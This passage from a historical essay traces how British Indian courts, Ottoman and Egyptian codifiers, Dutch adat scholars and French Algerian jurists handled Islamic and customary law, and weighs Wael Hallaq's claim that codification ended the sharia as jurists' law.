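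The case depended on whether his gift was a hiba, which in Muslim law makes someone the owner of a thing, or an ariat, which only lends its use. Under the deed, she could manage the villages and spend the income on her "necessary expenses", which suggested an allowance for life. The first judge, a Muslim whose name is not given in the printed decision, consulted the Fatawa Alamgiri, the Arabic Hidaya with its commentaries, and several other works. He sorted the words a giver might use into those that always make a gift, those that imply one, and those that could mean either a gift or a loan. For example, "I give thee my robe, for one month" is a loan because it sets a time limit. He held that the widow had owned the villages outright because the deed plainly called them a gift.

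The High Court agreed, and so did the Privy Council. The judges in London praised the subordinate judge's learning and said they did "not think it necessary to discuss the authorities cited". Siddiqui points out that he had ignored the English textbooks and the precedents. His judgment shows that a subordinate judge in a British court could reason like a Hanafi jurist. But the Privy Council deferred to him partly because the High Court had vouched for his reputation, and nothing obliged it to defer to the next Muslim judge. In 1894 it dismissed Ameer Ali's much longer treatment of family endowments.

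### How Syed Mahmood argued

Syed Mahmood, son of the Muslim reformer and educator Sir Syed Ahmed Khan, studied law at Lincoln's Inn in London and attended Cambridge. In the pre-emption case of 1885, he showed that Hamilton had mistranslated the Arabic verb on which a Calcutta ruling relied. Correcting the verb was one step in his argument for letting a Muslim co-owner take the place of a Hindu buyer.

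Mahmood first had to show that Muslim law bound the court at all. An Act of 1871 required judges to apply it to inheritance, marriage and "any religious usage or institution", and to follow justice, equity and good conscience where no law applied. In 1874 most judges of his own court had held that they applied Muslim pre-emption between Muslims because it was fair, not because the Act required it. A judge who applies a rule only because it is fair may drop it when he finds it unfair. Mahmood replied that judges applying equity must follow existing law and cannot invent rules. He also argued that pre-emption completed the law of inheritance, which the Act covered. He knew of one estate that the heirs had divided into 23 shares, with each heir owning a separate share of every parcel. Without pre-emption, any of them could have sold to a stranger and brought him into the family's property.

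He then had to explain how Muslim law could affect a Hindu. He imagined a Muslim who dies leaving a widow, a son and a daughter, who transfer their shares to a Hindu, a Christian and a Parsi. If the three new owners dispute how much each has acquired, none of them is Muslim, but the court can only work out their shares by applying Muslim law, which gave the widow 3/24 of the estate, the son 14/24 and the daughter 7/24. Mahmood concluded that the law to apply depends on how the right arose, not on the religion of the parties. In the case before him, the Hindu buyer had bought a Muslim's share of a house, so he took it subject to the co-owner's right.

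The Calcutta judges reasonably objected that if the co-owner's right existed before the sale, he should have been able to forbid the sale or give up his right in advance, and Muslim law let him do neither. Mahmood answered that a co-owner cannot sensibly decide until he knows who the buyer is and what he has paid, because he may have no objection to the buyer or be unable to match the price.

The sayings of the Prophet also posed a difficulty. In one version it is "not lawful" for an owner to sell before telling his co-owner, while in another it is "not proper". If such a sale were unlawful, it might be void, but no jurist accepted that it was. Mahmood cited the medieval commentator Nawawi, who took both phrases to express moral disapproval. He admitted that separating moral from legal duties was among the hardest parts of applying Muslim law. None of this was in Hamilton's translation, so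 a judge who knew only English could not have followed the dispute between the two Arabic phrases.

Mahmood used English law almost as freely as Arabic texts. Citing Latin maxims in support, he compared pre-emption to an easement, a right over a neighbour's land, such as the right to stop him building on it. That right exists before the neighbour starts building, just as pre-emption exists before the sale. Legal History Blog's *Siddiqui on Syed Mahmood* (2019) reports Siddiqui's view that Mahmood "both legitimated and resisted colonial judicial power". The judgment supports this view, since he defended a Hanafi rule by making it look familiar to English lawyers.

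### What other courts did with the judgment

Mahmood's view prevailed. The Allahabad High Court's *Some Leading Judicial Precedents of Our Court* says that the ruling "has held the field ever since". The court may overrate its own rulings, but Guenther also treats this one as the standard authority. He finds similar conclusions about pre-emption in a 1914 Privy Council judgment by Sir John Edge, who had been Mahmood's adversary while chief justice at Allahabad.

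The idea that pre-emption burdens the land itself survived independence. In *Shri Audh Behari Singh v. Gajadhar Jaipuria and Others* (1954), a case about a local custom of pre-emption in the city of Banaras, the Supreme Court of India held that the right attached to the land and bound its owners whatever their religion. Mahmood had written that Muslim judges brought pre-emption to India and that Hindus then adopted it as a custom, even in villages with no Muslims. So pre-emption had already spread between communities before the British arrived, and it continued to do so in their courts.

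Yet by winning, Syed Mahmood also helped to freeze the law. His reading became a precedent, so a later scholar who found a better text would have had to persuade a court to depart from it. Tahir Mahmood, a modern Indian jurist whom Guenther quotes, describes court rulings as a "source" of Islamic law in India. Syed Mahmood had also absorbed some British assumptions. In 1884 he called the Fatawa Alamgiri "the great Code of Muhammadan Law" that Aurangzeb had promulgated, although the emperor never made it a binding code.

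### Saying "amin" aloud

Another of Mahmood's cases concerned how Muslims said "amin" (amen) in prayer. Hanafis in India usually said it quietly after the opening chapter of the Quran, while the Ahl-i Hadith, a movement that refused to be bound by any one school of law, said it aloud. In the mid-1880s a magistrate convicted three men of disturbing a religious assembly after they said it aloud in a mosque. He thought it "useless to inquire" whether doing so was lawful.

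Mahmood's colleagues sent the case back for retrial without waiting for his opinion. In his dissent he argued that the court had to decide under Muslim law whether the men had a right to pray in this way before it could decide whether they had committed a crime. He found no Hanafi authority for the idea that one man's loud "amin" spoils his neighbour's prayer. He warned that if annoying other worshippers was enough for a conviction, a minority would be at the mercy of the majority. In 1889, when the dispute returned in two civil suits, he said there was no such thing as a "Hanafi mosque", because a mosque belongs to God and any Muslim may worship there.

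In 1891 the Privy Council heard a similar dispute about an imam. According to Guenther, the judges noted that nobody had shown them a code of Sunni ritual like the one that governed services in the Church of England. Hamilton had left the Hidaya's chapter on prayer out of his translation because he thought it useless in property cases. So the judges relied on Mahmood's judgments, which protected variety in worship. They had looked for a code, as the freezing thesis would predict, but they adopted a Muslim judge's account of why the jurists had none on this point.

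The historian Julia Stephens argues in *Governing Islam* that Muslims and officials fought throughout British rule over where religious law ended and the state's ordinary law began. The "amin" cases and an 1888 inheritance case were partly about this boundary. Under Muslim law, a man can make someone his legitimate heir by acknowledging him as his son. If this was a rule of proof, the Evidence Act of 1872 had replaced it. Mahmood and a British colleague, Sir Douglas Straight, used Hanafi texts to show that it was part of inheritance law, which kept it in force.

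### Who could choose a court

In 1890, a person with a family dispute could take it to a British court, a caste council, a local notable or a qadi, or write to a mufti. Only the court could send officials to seize land, but it cost money and required documents, though most people could not read. A mufti's opinion carried religious weight, but the losing side could ignore it. A council could put pressure on a neighbour, but its members might be related to him. A daughter whose brothers relied on custom had good reason to prefer a judge who followed the Quran, while they had as much reason to keep the matter in the village.

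Anderson finds that the courts attracted mainly landed families and other local notables, who used them to settle disputes with one another and to strengthen their hold over cultivators. Powerful men used the courts or force, whichever suited them. Some early district administrators in the north took over land under their political control and then had themselves recorded as its legal owners. Guenther notes that Mahmood himself criticised the expense of the courts and the language they worked in.

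Some people in the law reports had not chosen to go to court. The three men who said "amin" aloud were defendants in a criminal trial, and many widows were there only because a relative had sued them. Cases that reached the High Courts usually involved land or enough money to pay for an appeal, so we can learn much more from them about families like Wali-un-nissa's than about her tenants.

### Using the courts and controlling them

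Defenders of the freezing thesis can reply that Indians used the legal system without controlling it. Mahmood owed his post to the British and resigned under pressure in 1892. The Privy Council accepted his view of mosques but rejected his view of Shia endowments. A judge who disliked the result under Islamic law could often avoid it. Islamic Law Blog finds that litigants learned to quote the English translations for themselves, but describes a custody case involving a prostitute and her younger sister in which judges appealed to "welfare" to avoid applying Islamic law.

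This reply is right that the British made the final decisions. Indians could win an argument in court only on terms that British judges accepted, and they needed a statute to reverse a ruling from London, as Jinnah did for family endowments. But control was a matter of degree, since the Parsis largely wrote their own marriage law and some of Thanawi's proposals on divorce became law. The reply also barely covers results, which mattered most to the people involved. Wali-un-nissa's heirs, for example, might have lost two villages if the unnamed judge had relied on a textbook.

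In her 2025 book *Islamic Law on Trial*, Siddiqui accepts that the British violently displaced Muslim legal authority but argues that Muslims still championed Islamic law from inside the colonial courts. She thinks this produced a system that looked legitimate to both Muslim practitioners and the British. Georgetown University in Qatar's *New Book Reveals Islamic Law Wasn’t Erased Under the British Raj* describes her research in court archives, government records and madrasa collections, in Urdu and Arabic as well as English. These sources are broader than the printed law reports, but they favour people who left writings, and a judge or jurist who spent his life defending Islamic law had reason to think he had preserved it.

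### Did the courts make people "Muslims"?

The claim about identity is the hardest to test. Courts did generally make litigants with mixed or local religious practices appear as either Hindu or "Muhammadan", and after 1871 the census sorted people too. Judges even had to define a Muslim, and in 1922 the High Court at Madras settled on anyone who accepted Muhammad's prophethood and the supreme authority of the Quran. Anderson argues that groups seeking favours from the state learned to organise along the same lines. He thinks even the Shariat Act of 1937, which Muslims themselves demanded, reflected a view of the sharia that British courts had reshaped.

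He warns, however, against giving colonial law too much importance as a cause. Scholars at Deoband and elsewhere were rereading the Quran and the Prophet's sayings for their own reasons. Shah Waliullah of Delhi, who died in 1762, had urged Muslims to go beyond strict loyalty to one school before Hastings set up any courts. The courts and the reformers both turned to texts, but that does not show that either led the other to do so. The courts' labels probably shaped political demands more than religious reform, because a group needed a recognised name to petition the government.

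### Disputes that left no record

The two sides agree more than their slogans suggest. Both accept that translations and precedents shaped judges' decisions, that the scholars lost their official place, and that Indians kept arguing about the law. Anderson himself says that communities settled most disputes locally and that colonial courts sometimes had little effect on what people did. He is mainly describing the law in the judges' books, which could become rigid while the law Lhost describes, which people used when they married or wrote to a mufti, kept changing.

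In the newer research, Lhost, Siddiqui and Stephens write mainly about Muslims, and Sharafi writes about Parsis. Their findings do not show that pandits kept reshaping Hindu law in the same way, and the British courts' refusal to recognise any digest later than Jagannatha's suggests that pandits had less success. No one has a good measure of how fast either Hindu or Islamic law was changing before 1772, so no one can firmly claim that the change later slowed down.

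Most disputes over land, dower or divorce never reached a British judge. Caste councils that settled them by discussion left few records, and families that gave in to a powerful uncle left none. Even the qadis' and muftis' papers record only part of what happened. A register shows that a couple married but not whether the husband ever paid the dower, and a fatwa gives a wife's question and the mufti's answer but not whether her husband followed it.

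## Did other governments codify differently?

While British judges were building up precedents on Hindu and Muslim law, other governments were also putting Islamic law or local custom into fixed written form. The Ottoman Empire and its largely self-governing province of Egypt, which Britain occupied in 1882, had Muslim rulers. The Dutch in what is now Indonesia and the French in Algeria were colonial rulers like the British.

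| | Who wrote the rules | Main sources | Enacted? | What happened to the scholars | How the rules could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottoman Empire | Ottoman jurists and officials | Hanafi law, later other schools and European codes | Yes, in 1869–76 and 1917 | Their office lost control of drafting and of the courts | By the sultan's order or by statute |
| Egypt | Egyptian jurists, often with French models | Hanafi law, French codes, other schools | Yes, except Qadri's family law | They kept separate courts until the end of 1955 | By statute |
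| Dutch East Indies | Dutch professors and officials | Local custom | No | Islamic judges on Java lost inheritance cases in 1937 | By evidence of a new custom |
| French Algeria | A French law professor and a mostly French commission | Maliki and Hanafi law, French court rulings | No | Qadis kept family cases, under French judges | By the rulings of French judges |

### The Mecelle

The Ottoman government began by borrowing French law. Max-EuP's *Turkish Civil Code and the Turkish Code of Obligations* (2012), an encyclopedia article, notes that the empire's commercial code of 1850 and maritime code of 1863 were translations of the French commercial code. The grand vizier Âlî Pasha wanted to adopt the French Civil Code too, and the French pressed for it. Ahmed Cevdet Pasha, a statesman trained as a religious scholar, wanted to codify Islamic law instead. According to İstanbul Tarihi's *Mecelle-i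 Ahkâm-ı Adliyye*, Cevdet prevailed and led the commission that drafted the new code, the Mecelle. The commission published the first part on 20 April 1869 and the last on 15 September 1876.

The *Mecelle-i Ahkâm-ı Adliyye* (Mecelle) has 1,851 numbered articles in sixteen books, on subjects such as sale, hire, debt and evidence. Article 1 defines fiqh and lists marriage among fiqh's subjects, but the code has no book on marriage. The commission left marriage, divorce and inheritance to the sharia courts, where qadis went on consulting the jurists' works. Ninety-nine general maxims follow the definition, including that hardship brings ease and that nobody can deny that rules change with the times. The commission usually gave a single Hanafi rule where the *Fatawa Alamgiri* records several opinions.

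The empire's religious establishment resented the commission. Its head, the Shaykh al-Islam, or chief mufti, already employed many jurists. In March 1869 an opposition newspaper asked whether Cevdet's commission was going to invent a new sharia. Sarıtaş (2025), in *Avrupa Hukukunun Hukuk-ı Aile Kararnamesi Üzerindeki Etkisi*, recounts that the Shaykh al-Islam, Hasan Efendi, complained to the sultan about the book on transferring debts. The commission had followed a weak opinion of Zufar, another pupil of Abu Hanifa, and Hasan Efendi said this would never have happened if his own office had drafted the book. Cevdet lost his post, and the commission moved to the chief mufti's office. He later returned and finished the work. The quarrel shows that Muslim control of the drafting did not settle which Muslims could decide what the law was.

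Ottoman jurists had a recognised way to change a rule. Under article 1801 of the Mecelle, judges had to follow a particular jurist on a disputed question if the sultan ordered it. But the government made little use of this power. Sönmez (2025), in *Mecelle-i Ahkâm-ı Adliyye'nin Tadil Edilmesine Yönelik Yapılan Çalışmalar*, finds that the commission stopped work in 1889 and resumed only in 1909. He blames political caution and outside pressure for keeping the Mecelle so narrowly Hanafi in the first place. A new civil code commission met in August 1916. Its members were mostly deputies, judges and officials, with a German law teacher as adviser. They agreed to choose among the opinions of all the jurists according to the needs of the time, and to borrow foreign rules that did not clash with Islamic law.

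Another commission was still working on amendments in 1924. Two years later the new Turkish republic replaced the Mecelle with a civil code based on Switzerland's. Çigdem (2005), in *Ahmed Cevdet Pasha (1823-1895)*, counts 57 years of use, from the first part to the repeal.

### The Ottoman family law of 1917

Ottoman wives faced the same problem with Hanafi divorce law that Thanawi later tackled in India. In 1914 the Shaykh al-Islam, Hayri Efendi, set up a committee in his fatwa office and let it draw on the other three Sunni schools. In 1916 the sultan approved two fatwas that let a wife ask a court to end her marriage if her husband was missing, had gone mad or had a disease such as leprosy. Leaders of the ruling party accused Hayri Efendi of usurping Parliament's power to make law, and he resigned. The government then gave the job of codifying family law to the Ministry of Justice.

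The drafters worked from principles that a committee under Seyyid Bey, a deputy and specialist in legal theory, had laid down in 1916. They could use any school and adopt foreign rules that did not contradict Islamic law, but they had to write clearly enough to leave judges little discretion. Sarıtaş shows that they took some rules from European civil codes, such as a minimum age of marriage, public notice before a wedding and limits on a guardian's power to marry off a child, and then found Muslim jurists whose opinions could support them. She does not consider this wholesale borrowing, because each rule still had to pass a test in Islamic legal theory. A sceptic could reply that few rules would fail that test when the drafters could choose from every jurist in history.

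The Ottoman government issued its family law on 25 October 1917 as a temporary measure, without taking it to Parliament, probably because it expected to lose the vote. The law's 157 articles set separate rules for Muslims, Christians and Jews. *1917 Tarihli Osmanlı Hukūk-ı Âile Kararnâmesi'ne Yöneltilen Eleştiriler* (Durmuş and Yargı, 2019) examines the objections, which came from Muslim scholars as well as non-Muslims. Conservatives disliked the clauses on second wives and the age of marriage, and the non-Muslim minorities had run their own family law until then. A new government repealed the law in June 1919.

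It lasted much longer in places the empire had just lost. Hızır Asrav writes in *İlk Modern Aile Hukuku Kanunumuz* that it shaped family law in Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and Palestine, and that some of these places applied it until recently.

### Egypt's two kinds of law

Muhammad Qadri Pasha had helped translate the French codes into Arabic. In 1875 he arranged the Hanafi rules of family law in the same way, as numbered articles, but Egypt never enacted his code. Renucci (2005), in *Le statut personnel des indigènes*, reports that the government did not dare impose a Hanafi work on a people who mostly followed the Maliki and Shafi'i schools. It also feared being accused of claiming a right to legislate on Islam. Students nevertheless learned the law from Qadri's book, and courts consulted it.

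For most other subjects, Egypt took its codes from France, as Âlî Pasha had wanted the Ottomans to do. In 1875 it adopted a set for the new Mixed Courts, which heard cases involving foreigners, and in 1883 a similar set for Egyptians. According to *Locating Islamic Law in Egypt*, the jurist Abd al-Razzaq al-Sanhuri later explained this as a political bargain in which Egypt's ruler and his prime minister accepted French law to limit the capitulations, the treaties that exempted foreigners from local justice.

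Egypt reformed family law by short statutes. Law 25 of 1920 let a wife ask a judge for a divorce if her husband did not support her. A 1929 law let her do so if he harmed her, and counted three divorces pronounced at once as one, so that he could still take her back. Much of this came from the Maliki school, which Indian scholars also drew on for the Act of 1939. Abu-Odeh's *Modernizing Muslim Family Law* places Egypt and Jordan only midway between traditional Hanafi doctrine and Tunisia, whose reforms went furthest. She finds that the jurists' old rules, with complex modifications, still make up family law across the Arab world.

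By the 1930s Egypt needed a single civil code, because the Mixed Courts were due to close in 1949. According to Hill in *The Place and Significance of Islamic Law in the Life and Work*, the government appointed a committee that included Sanhuri in March 1936 and disbanded it three months later for reasons that were never entirely clear. Sanhuri later drafted the code with Édouard Lambert, his former teacher in France. Parliament passed it in 1948, and it took effect the following year.

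Under the first article of Sanhuri's Egyptian civil code, a judge who finds no answer in the code must turn to custom, then to the principles of the sharia, and then to natural law and equity. In British India, judges had gone directly from religious law to equity. Sanhuri also kept some rules from the Muslim jurists, including pre-emption, the co-owner's right that Syed Mahmood had defended at Allahabad. But he took most of the code from existing Egyptian law and modern European codes, and he left out marriage and divorce. Some opponents wanted a code derived from the Quran and the Prophet's example from the start, and they were insulted that the sharia ranked behind custom.

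### Dutch scholars and the village

The Dutch also began with Islamic books. In 1761, eleven years before Hastings's plan, the Dutch East India Company published a compendium of law for Muslims living around Batavia, now Jakarta. In the nineteenth century L. W. C. van den Berg, a scholar and colonial official, gave this approach a theoretical basis when he held that a people who accepted Islam accepted the whole of its law. BINUS University's *Debates about the Place of Islamic Law in Society* (2019) notes that scholars who held this view called local practices contrary to Islamic law "anomalies".

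Christiaan Snouck Hurgronje, an Arabist who advised the colonial government, reversed the theory. Rifqi (2021), in *The Superiority of Customary Law over Islamic Law*, traces Snouck Hurgronje's view to what he saw in several places, including the mosque porches where Islamic judges sat. He found that most people lived by adat, their local custom. This led to the reception theory, under which an Islamic rule applied only where local custom had received it.

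Suppose a Javanese farmer dies, leaving three fields of equal value to a son and a daughter. Under Islamic law the son gets two fields and the daughter one. If the village has always divided land equally, van den Berg would still give the son two, because he would treat the custom as a mistake. Under the reception theory, each child gets a field and a half, and the son could get two fields only by showing that his village followed the two-to-one rule.

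Cornelis van Vollenhoven, a professor at Leiden from 1901 until his death in 1933, turned the study of adat into a discipline. He sorted a vast amount of ethnographic writing into nineteen "law areas", regions whose customs he thought similar enough to describe together. KITLV, a Dutch research institute, published a selection of his work in English, with chapters on Aceh, Java and the Minangkabau of Sumatra, whose ancestral land passes through the mother's line. Colebrooke had similarly divided Hindu India into two schools, but with much less evidence.

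Van Vollenhoven also opposed the government. According to Zainal and Zaini's *Kebijakan Hukum Vrijwillige*, officials wanted one law for everybody, while most scholars wanted separate law for Indonesians. In 1928 Van Vollenhoven wrote that adat law alone "satisfies eastern needs and speaks to eastern hearts" (quoted in Latipulhayat 2017, *Khazanah*). He also argued that under adat law villages held rights over the uncultivated land around them, which would have meant that the government could not treat that land as its own and lease it to plantations. By the end of the 1920s the plan for a single Western code had stalled.

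He was less help to Muslims who wanted Islamic law. In 1929 the Dutch restricted Islamic courts to cases that adat assigned to them, and in 1937 they moved inheritance cases on Java and Madura from Islamic judges to ordinary courts that applied adat. The same year, the Shariat Act moved Muslim inheritance in British India from custom toward Islamic law. After independence, the Indonesian jurist Hazairin called the reception theory the devil's theory.

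Van Vollenhoven visited the Indies only twice, and he and his pupils decided which habits counted as "law". Some later critics say that the Leiden scholars invented the law they claimed to record, but they did not make up its contents, because villagers certainly had rules about land and marriage and expected one another to keep them. The scholars did separate adat from Islam more sharply than many Indonesians did. The Minangkabau have a saying that adat rests on the sharia and the sharia on the Quran. For someone who believes that, it makes little sense to ask whether custom has "received" an Islamic rule.

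*Law and Anthropology in the Netherlands*, a survey of the field, concludes that adat studies became an increasingly conservative and shallow legal science in the last two decades of Dutch rule. The Dutch had set out to follow living practice, but like the revenue officers in the Punjab, they ended up with books about it. A judge could still accept evidence that a custom had changed, but he would probably have checked the books first.

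### Old books and mountain customs in Algeria

The French took Algiers in 1830 and promised to respect its people's religion. Most Algerian Muslims followed the Maliki school, so French judges relied on translations of a short manual by Khalil, a fourteenth-century Egyptian jurist. One translator, Seignette, published it as *Code musulman*, with more than 2,000 numbered articles. Renucci finds that the French learned local law mostly by translating and rearranging old books, and seldom by large studies of what people did. Marcel Morand, dean of the law faculty at Algiers, and his colleague Émile Larcher complained that the courts had "re-Islamised" the law by applying Khalil's manual to people whose own practice had moved away from it.

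The main exception was Kabylia, the mountainous region east of Algiers, where people spoke Berber and had their own customs. French officials preferred Kabyles to Arabs. They believed that Kabyles were more democratic, more monogamous and even of Gallic descent (Ghabrial 2014, *Le 'fiqh francisé'*). In 1872–73 General Adolphe Hanoteau and a judge, Aristide Letourneux, published a large study of Kabyle custom, which French judges came to use almost as a code. One of its rules denied daughters any inheritance, so the French preserved a disadvantage for Kabyle women that Islamic law would have reduced.

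In 1950 the Algiers professor Georges-Henri Bousquet attacked what he called the cult of Hanoteau and Letourneux. According to Renucci, he complained that their book on Kabyle custom was so good that nobody felt the need for new research. Judges therefore kept relying on it, which gave it authority among the Kabyles too. A poor record might have done less harm, because someone would have replaced it.

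The French wanted land in Algeria for settlers, including land in endowments, which Algerians call habous. An ordinance of 1844 prevented Algerians from challenging a sale to a European on the ground that the land was habous. The Warnier Act of 1873 went further and brought land under French private property law. After these laws, French scholars argued that family endowments did not belong to the protected law of personal status and were not properly Islamic. As *Orientalism, Colonialism, and Legal History* points out, citizens of the colonial powers also wrote the first European studies of Islamic law, so later readers learned the subject partly from participants in these disputes. Muslim governments had interfered with endowments too. Deguilhem notes that the Ottomans were already bringing the management of public and religious endowments under the state before colonial rule, though for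 different ends.

### Morand's unenacted code

In March 1905 the governor-general, Célestin Jonnart, appointed a commission of sixteen to codify Muslim law in Algeria. Five members were Muslims, including two qadis and a teacher from the Algiers madrasa. Morand wrote the 543-page draft, which appeared in 1916 as *Avant-projet de Code présenté à la Commission de Codification du droit musulman-algérien*.

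Like the Ottoman drafters a year later, Morand drew on different schools of law to get the rules he wanted. Under Maliki law, a father could marry off his virgin daughter without asking her, even in infancy, though she would not live with her husband until puberty. Hanafi law ended this power when she reached puberty, so Morand used Hanafi authorities to require the consent of both spouses. He set the age of puberty at eighteen for boys and fifteen for girls, the same ages the French Civil Code set for marriage. Renucci counts 176 articles on marriage, of which 131 refer to Qadri's unofficial Egyptian code and another fifteen copy it almost word for word.

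Some of Morand's changes went well beyond choosing between schools. All the schools forbid a Muslim woman to marry a non-Muslim, but Morand dropped the ban without an article saying so. He mentioned it only in a note to an article on inheritance, where he wrote that nobody in Algeria had ever thought of asking a court to apply it. He also let non-Muslims inherit from Muslims, partly because the old rule against this stood in the way of bringing French and Algerians together.

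Snouck Hurgronje objected to the French plan to codify Islamic law in Algeria in a 1911 lecture. He said that even the least important Muslim ruler had more authority over the sacred law in his people's eyes than the most powerful non-Muslim state. A code written by a few Frenchmen and some Muslim officials would therefore be suspect from the start. If Algerians obeyed it, he argued, that would prove only that France was strong enough to impose any other law just as easily.

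French lawyers worried that a code would freeze the law. The chief prosecutor at Algiers had said in 1904 that it might slow the courts' gradual introduction of French rules through their judgments. Larcher feared that it would preserve obsolete rules, though his opinion of the project improved once he saw Morand's work. He and the deputy Albin Rozet suggested leaving the draft unenacted, so that judges could consult it without having to obey it. The flexibility these critics wanted would have left French judges to adapt the law.

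Morand's draft code of Islamic law gave Algerians little certainty because the appeal court applied it inconsistently. In one case the court followed the draft and required a qadi's written record to prove a marriage. In December 1922 it accepted witnesses instead, because the draft was not law. Whether a wife without papers counted as married could therefore depend on which decision a judge preferred.

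Officials consulted the courts again in 1926. Of 106 qadis and heads of Muslim courts, 56 favoured enacting the draft, 27 opposed it and 23 gave no opinion. Of 110 French justices of the peace, 95 were in favour. In an earlier consultation, a small majority of the qadis had opposed the draft. The qadis' answers in 1926 are only weak evidence against Snouck Hurgronje's prediction, because the qadis worked for the French and the chief prosecutor suspected that some of those who gave no opinion had never seen the draft. The government still did not enact it.

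French judgments reached the qadis' courts anyway. Ghabrial describes a case from July 1933 in which both sides used French additions to Islamic law. Zohra bint Ahmed sued her former husband before the Muslim court at Médéa. Her lawyer said that her husband had divorced her without telling her while she was pregnant and visiting her parents. She claimed 600 francs a month and 2,000 francs in damages, relying on recent rulings of the appeal chamber in Algiers. His lawyer answered that she had left the marital home without permission, which the colonial state had made a criminal offence in 1924.

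### Which differences mattered

Muslim lawmakers had an advantage over the British and the French because they could say openly that they were changing the law and argue about whether Islam allowed it. But this did not guarantee acceptance. The Ottoman family law of 1917 lasted less than two years at home, and Egypt's government was too nervous to enact Qadri's articles. Insiders also disagreed about which of them should be in charge, and in both countries religious scholars lost authority to lawyers and ministries.

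Borrowing from several schools helped ordinary people more, especially wives who wanted a divorce. But anyone could use the method, and Morand, Thanawi and Seyyid Bey's colleagues did so for different purposes. Morand's readers could see that the rules he chose kept matching French law. Borrowing also tended to reduce the variety of opinion it drew on, as Jinnah's Act had done with the jurists' views on endowments.

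The power to amend probably mattered most, if a government was willing to use it. The Ottomans had this power but neglected it, and the Turkish republic later replaced the whole Mecelle. Egypt amended its law repeatedly, and in 2000 it reformed divorce again, letting a wife end her marriage without her husband's consent if she gave back her dower. British India's legislatures could also change the law, as the Acts of 1913, 1937 and 1939 show. But its government usually waited for Indians to demand a change, because it did not think their family law was its to reform. Wael Hallaq, a historian of Islamic law, thinks codification ended the jurists' way of making law no matter which government carried it out, so for him these differences matter less.

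A text can also become fixed without legislation. Musawah, a movement for equality in Muslim families, reports in its *Egypt Overview Table* (2023) that judges frequently turn to Qadri's compilation when Egypt's statutes do not cover a family matter. The compilation was almost 150 years old by then, and no government had ever enacted it.

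## Did codification end the sharia as jurists' law?

Wael Hallaq thinks a modern state cannot apply the sharia, however faithfully its codes copy the old rules. His critics mostly accept what he says about the codes, but they dispute his account of what came before them and question whether the jurists who once made the law have disappeared.

### Hallaq's argument

Hallaq (2009), in *An Introduction to Islamic Law*, argues roughly as follows:

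1. For about a thousand years, private jurists made Islamic law. Their authority came from their learning, and endowments paid for the colleges where they taught.
2. The jurists held many opinions on a single question, sometimes a dozen, and a qadi could choose the one that best suited the people before him.
3. Under a code, the state decides what the law is and gives one answer to each question.
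4. Modern states also took over the endowments, colleges and courts, so independent jurists could no longer support themselves or train successors.
5. What states now enforce as sharia is therefore state law, even where a code repeats a jurist's rule exactly.

Hallaq's *Maqāṣid and the Challenges of Modernity* (2011) adds that where custom or the jurists' doctrine still applies alongside a code, it applies only because the code permits it.

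Codification can change the legal basis of a litigant's share without changing the amount, so she might not notice the difference. In the earlier example, a Hanafi jurist gave the only daughter half of a 2,400-rupee estate. If a code also gives her half, she still receives 1,200 rupees. But her right to the money now comes from a legislature's vote, and the next legislature can change her share without persuading any jurist.

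Sudan shows how codifying a rule can change it. In the 1980s its government enacted the Quranic punishments, including amputation for theft. Jurists had attached conditions that made these penalties hard to impose. For instance, a thief kept his hand if the owner had not secured the goods properly. Shaham, in *Western Scholars on the Role of the ʿUlamaʾ in Adapting the Shariʿa*, reports that Aharon Layish and Gabriel Warburg found that the legislators left out the jurists' defences of doubt and mistake. The legislators could have included those defences in the statute, so the example counts more against them than against codes in general.

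### Layish and Messick

Layish, an Israeli historian of Islamic law, describes the same change as a move from jurists' law to statute. His *Islamic Law in the Modern World* (2014) also traces how religious scholars ceased to be the law's only interpreters. He judges whether a new rule belongs to the sharia by its makers' religious authority, not their methods. By this standard, Thanawi's 1933 treatise on divorce belongs to the sharia, but the Indian Act of 1939 does not, although its drafters adopted much of his work.

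Layish is less pessimistic than Hallaq, who has written that the traditional sharia has "gone without return". Layish thinks independent scholars could still revive it if they produced a new legal theory close to the classical one, and he partly blames them for not having done so. Shaham doubts they will. Most of the most able scholars now work for the state in some way, and students at al-Azhar, the Islamic university in Cairo, learn state law alongside the sharia.

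In *The Calligraphic State* (1993), the anthropologist Brinkley Messick traces this change in Ibb, a town in highland Yemen. Students there used to learn law by memorising a short manual and reciting it to a teacher, who explained what the text left unsaid. Muftis applied this knowledge to their neighbours' questions. After the revolution of 1962, the new republic set up state schools and began to turn the sharia into numbered articles, which an official could read without having studied under a teacher.

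No European power ever ruled the Yemeni highlands, so British judges misreading Arabic books cannot explain the changes Messick describes there. The Ottomans had governed the highlands for several decades, so there was some outside influence, but Messick's account supports Hallaq's view that codes change the law whoever writes them.

### Rulers who steered the law

Muslim rulers influenced legal doctrine long before they had codes, which casts doubt on the independence that Hallaq's first premise attributes to the jurists. Some of the best evidence is in Hallaq's own account of Greater Syria. When the Ottomans conquered it in 1516–17, most of its people and jurists belonged to the Shafi'i school. But anyone who wanted a senior legal post had to train as a Hanafi, and by the end of the nineteenth century only a tiny minority of Syrians were still Shafi'is. Hallaq writes of the Ottoman reforms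 that "the age of uniformity had begun".

Guy Burak goes further in *The Second Formation of Islamic Law* (2015), arguing that the Ottoman dynasty created its own branch of the Hanafi school by appointing muftis and deciding which books they should rely on. Samy Ayoub, in *Law, Empire, and the Sultan* (2020), shows that Hanafi jurists accepted the sultans' orders as authoritative and wrote them into their works. For example, sultans forbade qadis to hear most claims more than fifteen years old, and jurists added this limit to their manuals.

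Mughal emperors had less control. Masud uses the historian Rudolph Peters's three signs of an official school: the ruler backs one school, its doctrine is reduced to a single set of rulings, and judges have to follow them. He finds that the Hanafi school never had this status in Mughal India. Aurangzeb still pressured judges. After a rebellion in Gujarat, his chief qadi proposed light punishments for the Muslim prisoners and freedom for any Hindus who converted. Aurangzeb replied that this was the Hanafi answer and, to avoid losing control of the kingdom, told him to find another.

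Ahmed (2025) sees the Fatawa Alamgiri as part of a wider attempt by Aurangzeb's government to extend its reach into its subjects' daily lives. If he is right, a Muslim state in India had begun to centralise the law a century before Hastings. Much earlier, Ibn al-Muqaffa (d. 759), a secretary to the Abbasid caliphs, had proposed a single legal code for their empire, but it was never adopted.

Hallaq replies that rulers' intervention never went beyond "the peripheral and the marginal", especially in the substance of the law. But it is hard to see the conversion of Syria as marginal when, for instance, Hanafi jurists let an adult woman contract her own marriage and Shafi'is required her guardian to do it. Still, the sultans mostly chose between doctrines jurists had already worked out, and they left family law and contracts largely to the jurists. Even Aurangzeb asked his qadi for a different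 ruling instead of issuing one himself. Pre-modern jurists were therefore less independent than Hallaq suggests, but they still wrote most of the law, which they no longer do under a code.

### How much choice did a judge have?

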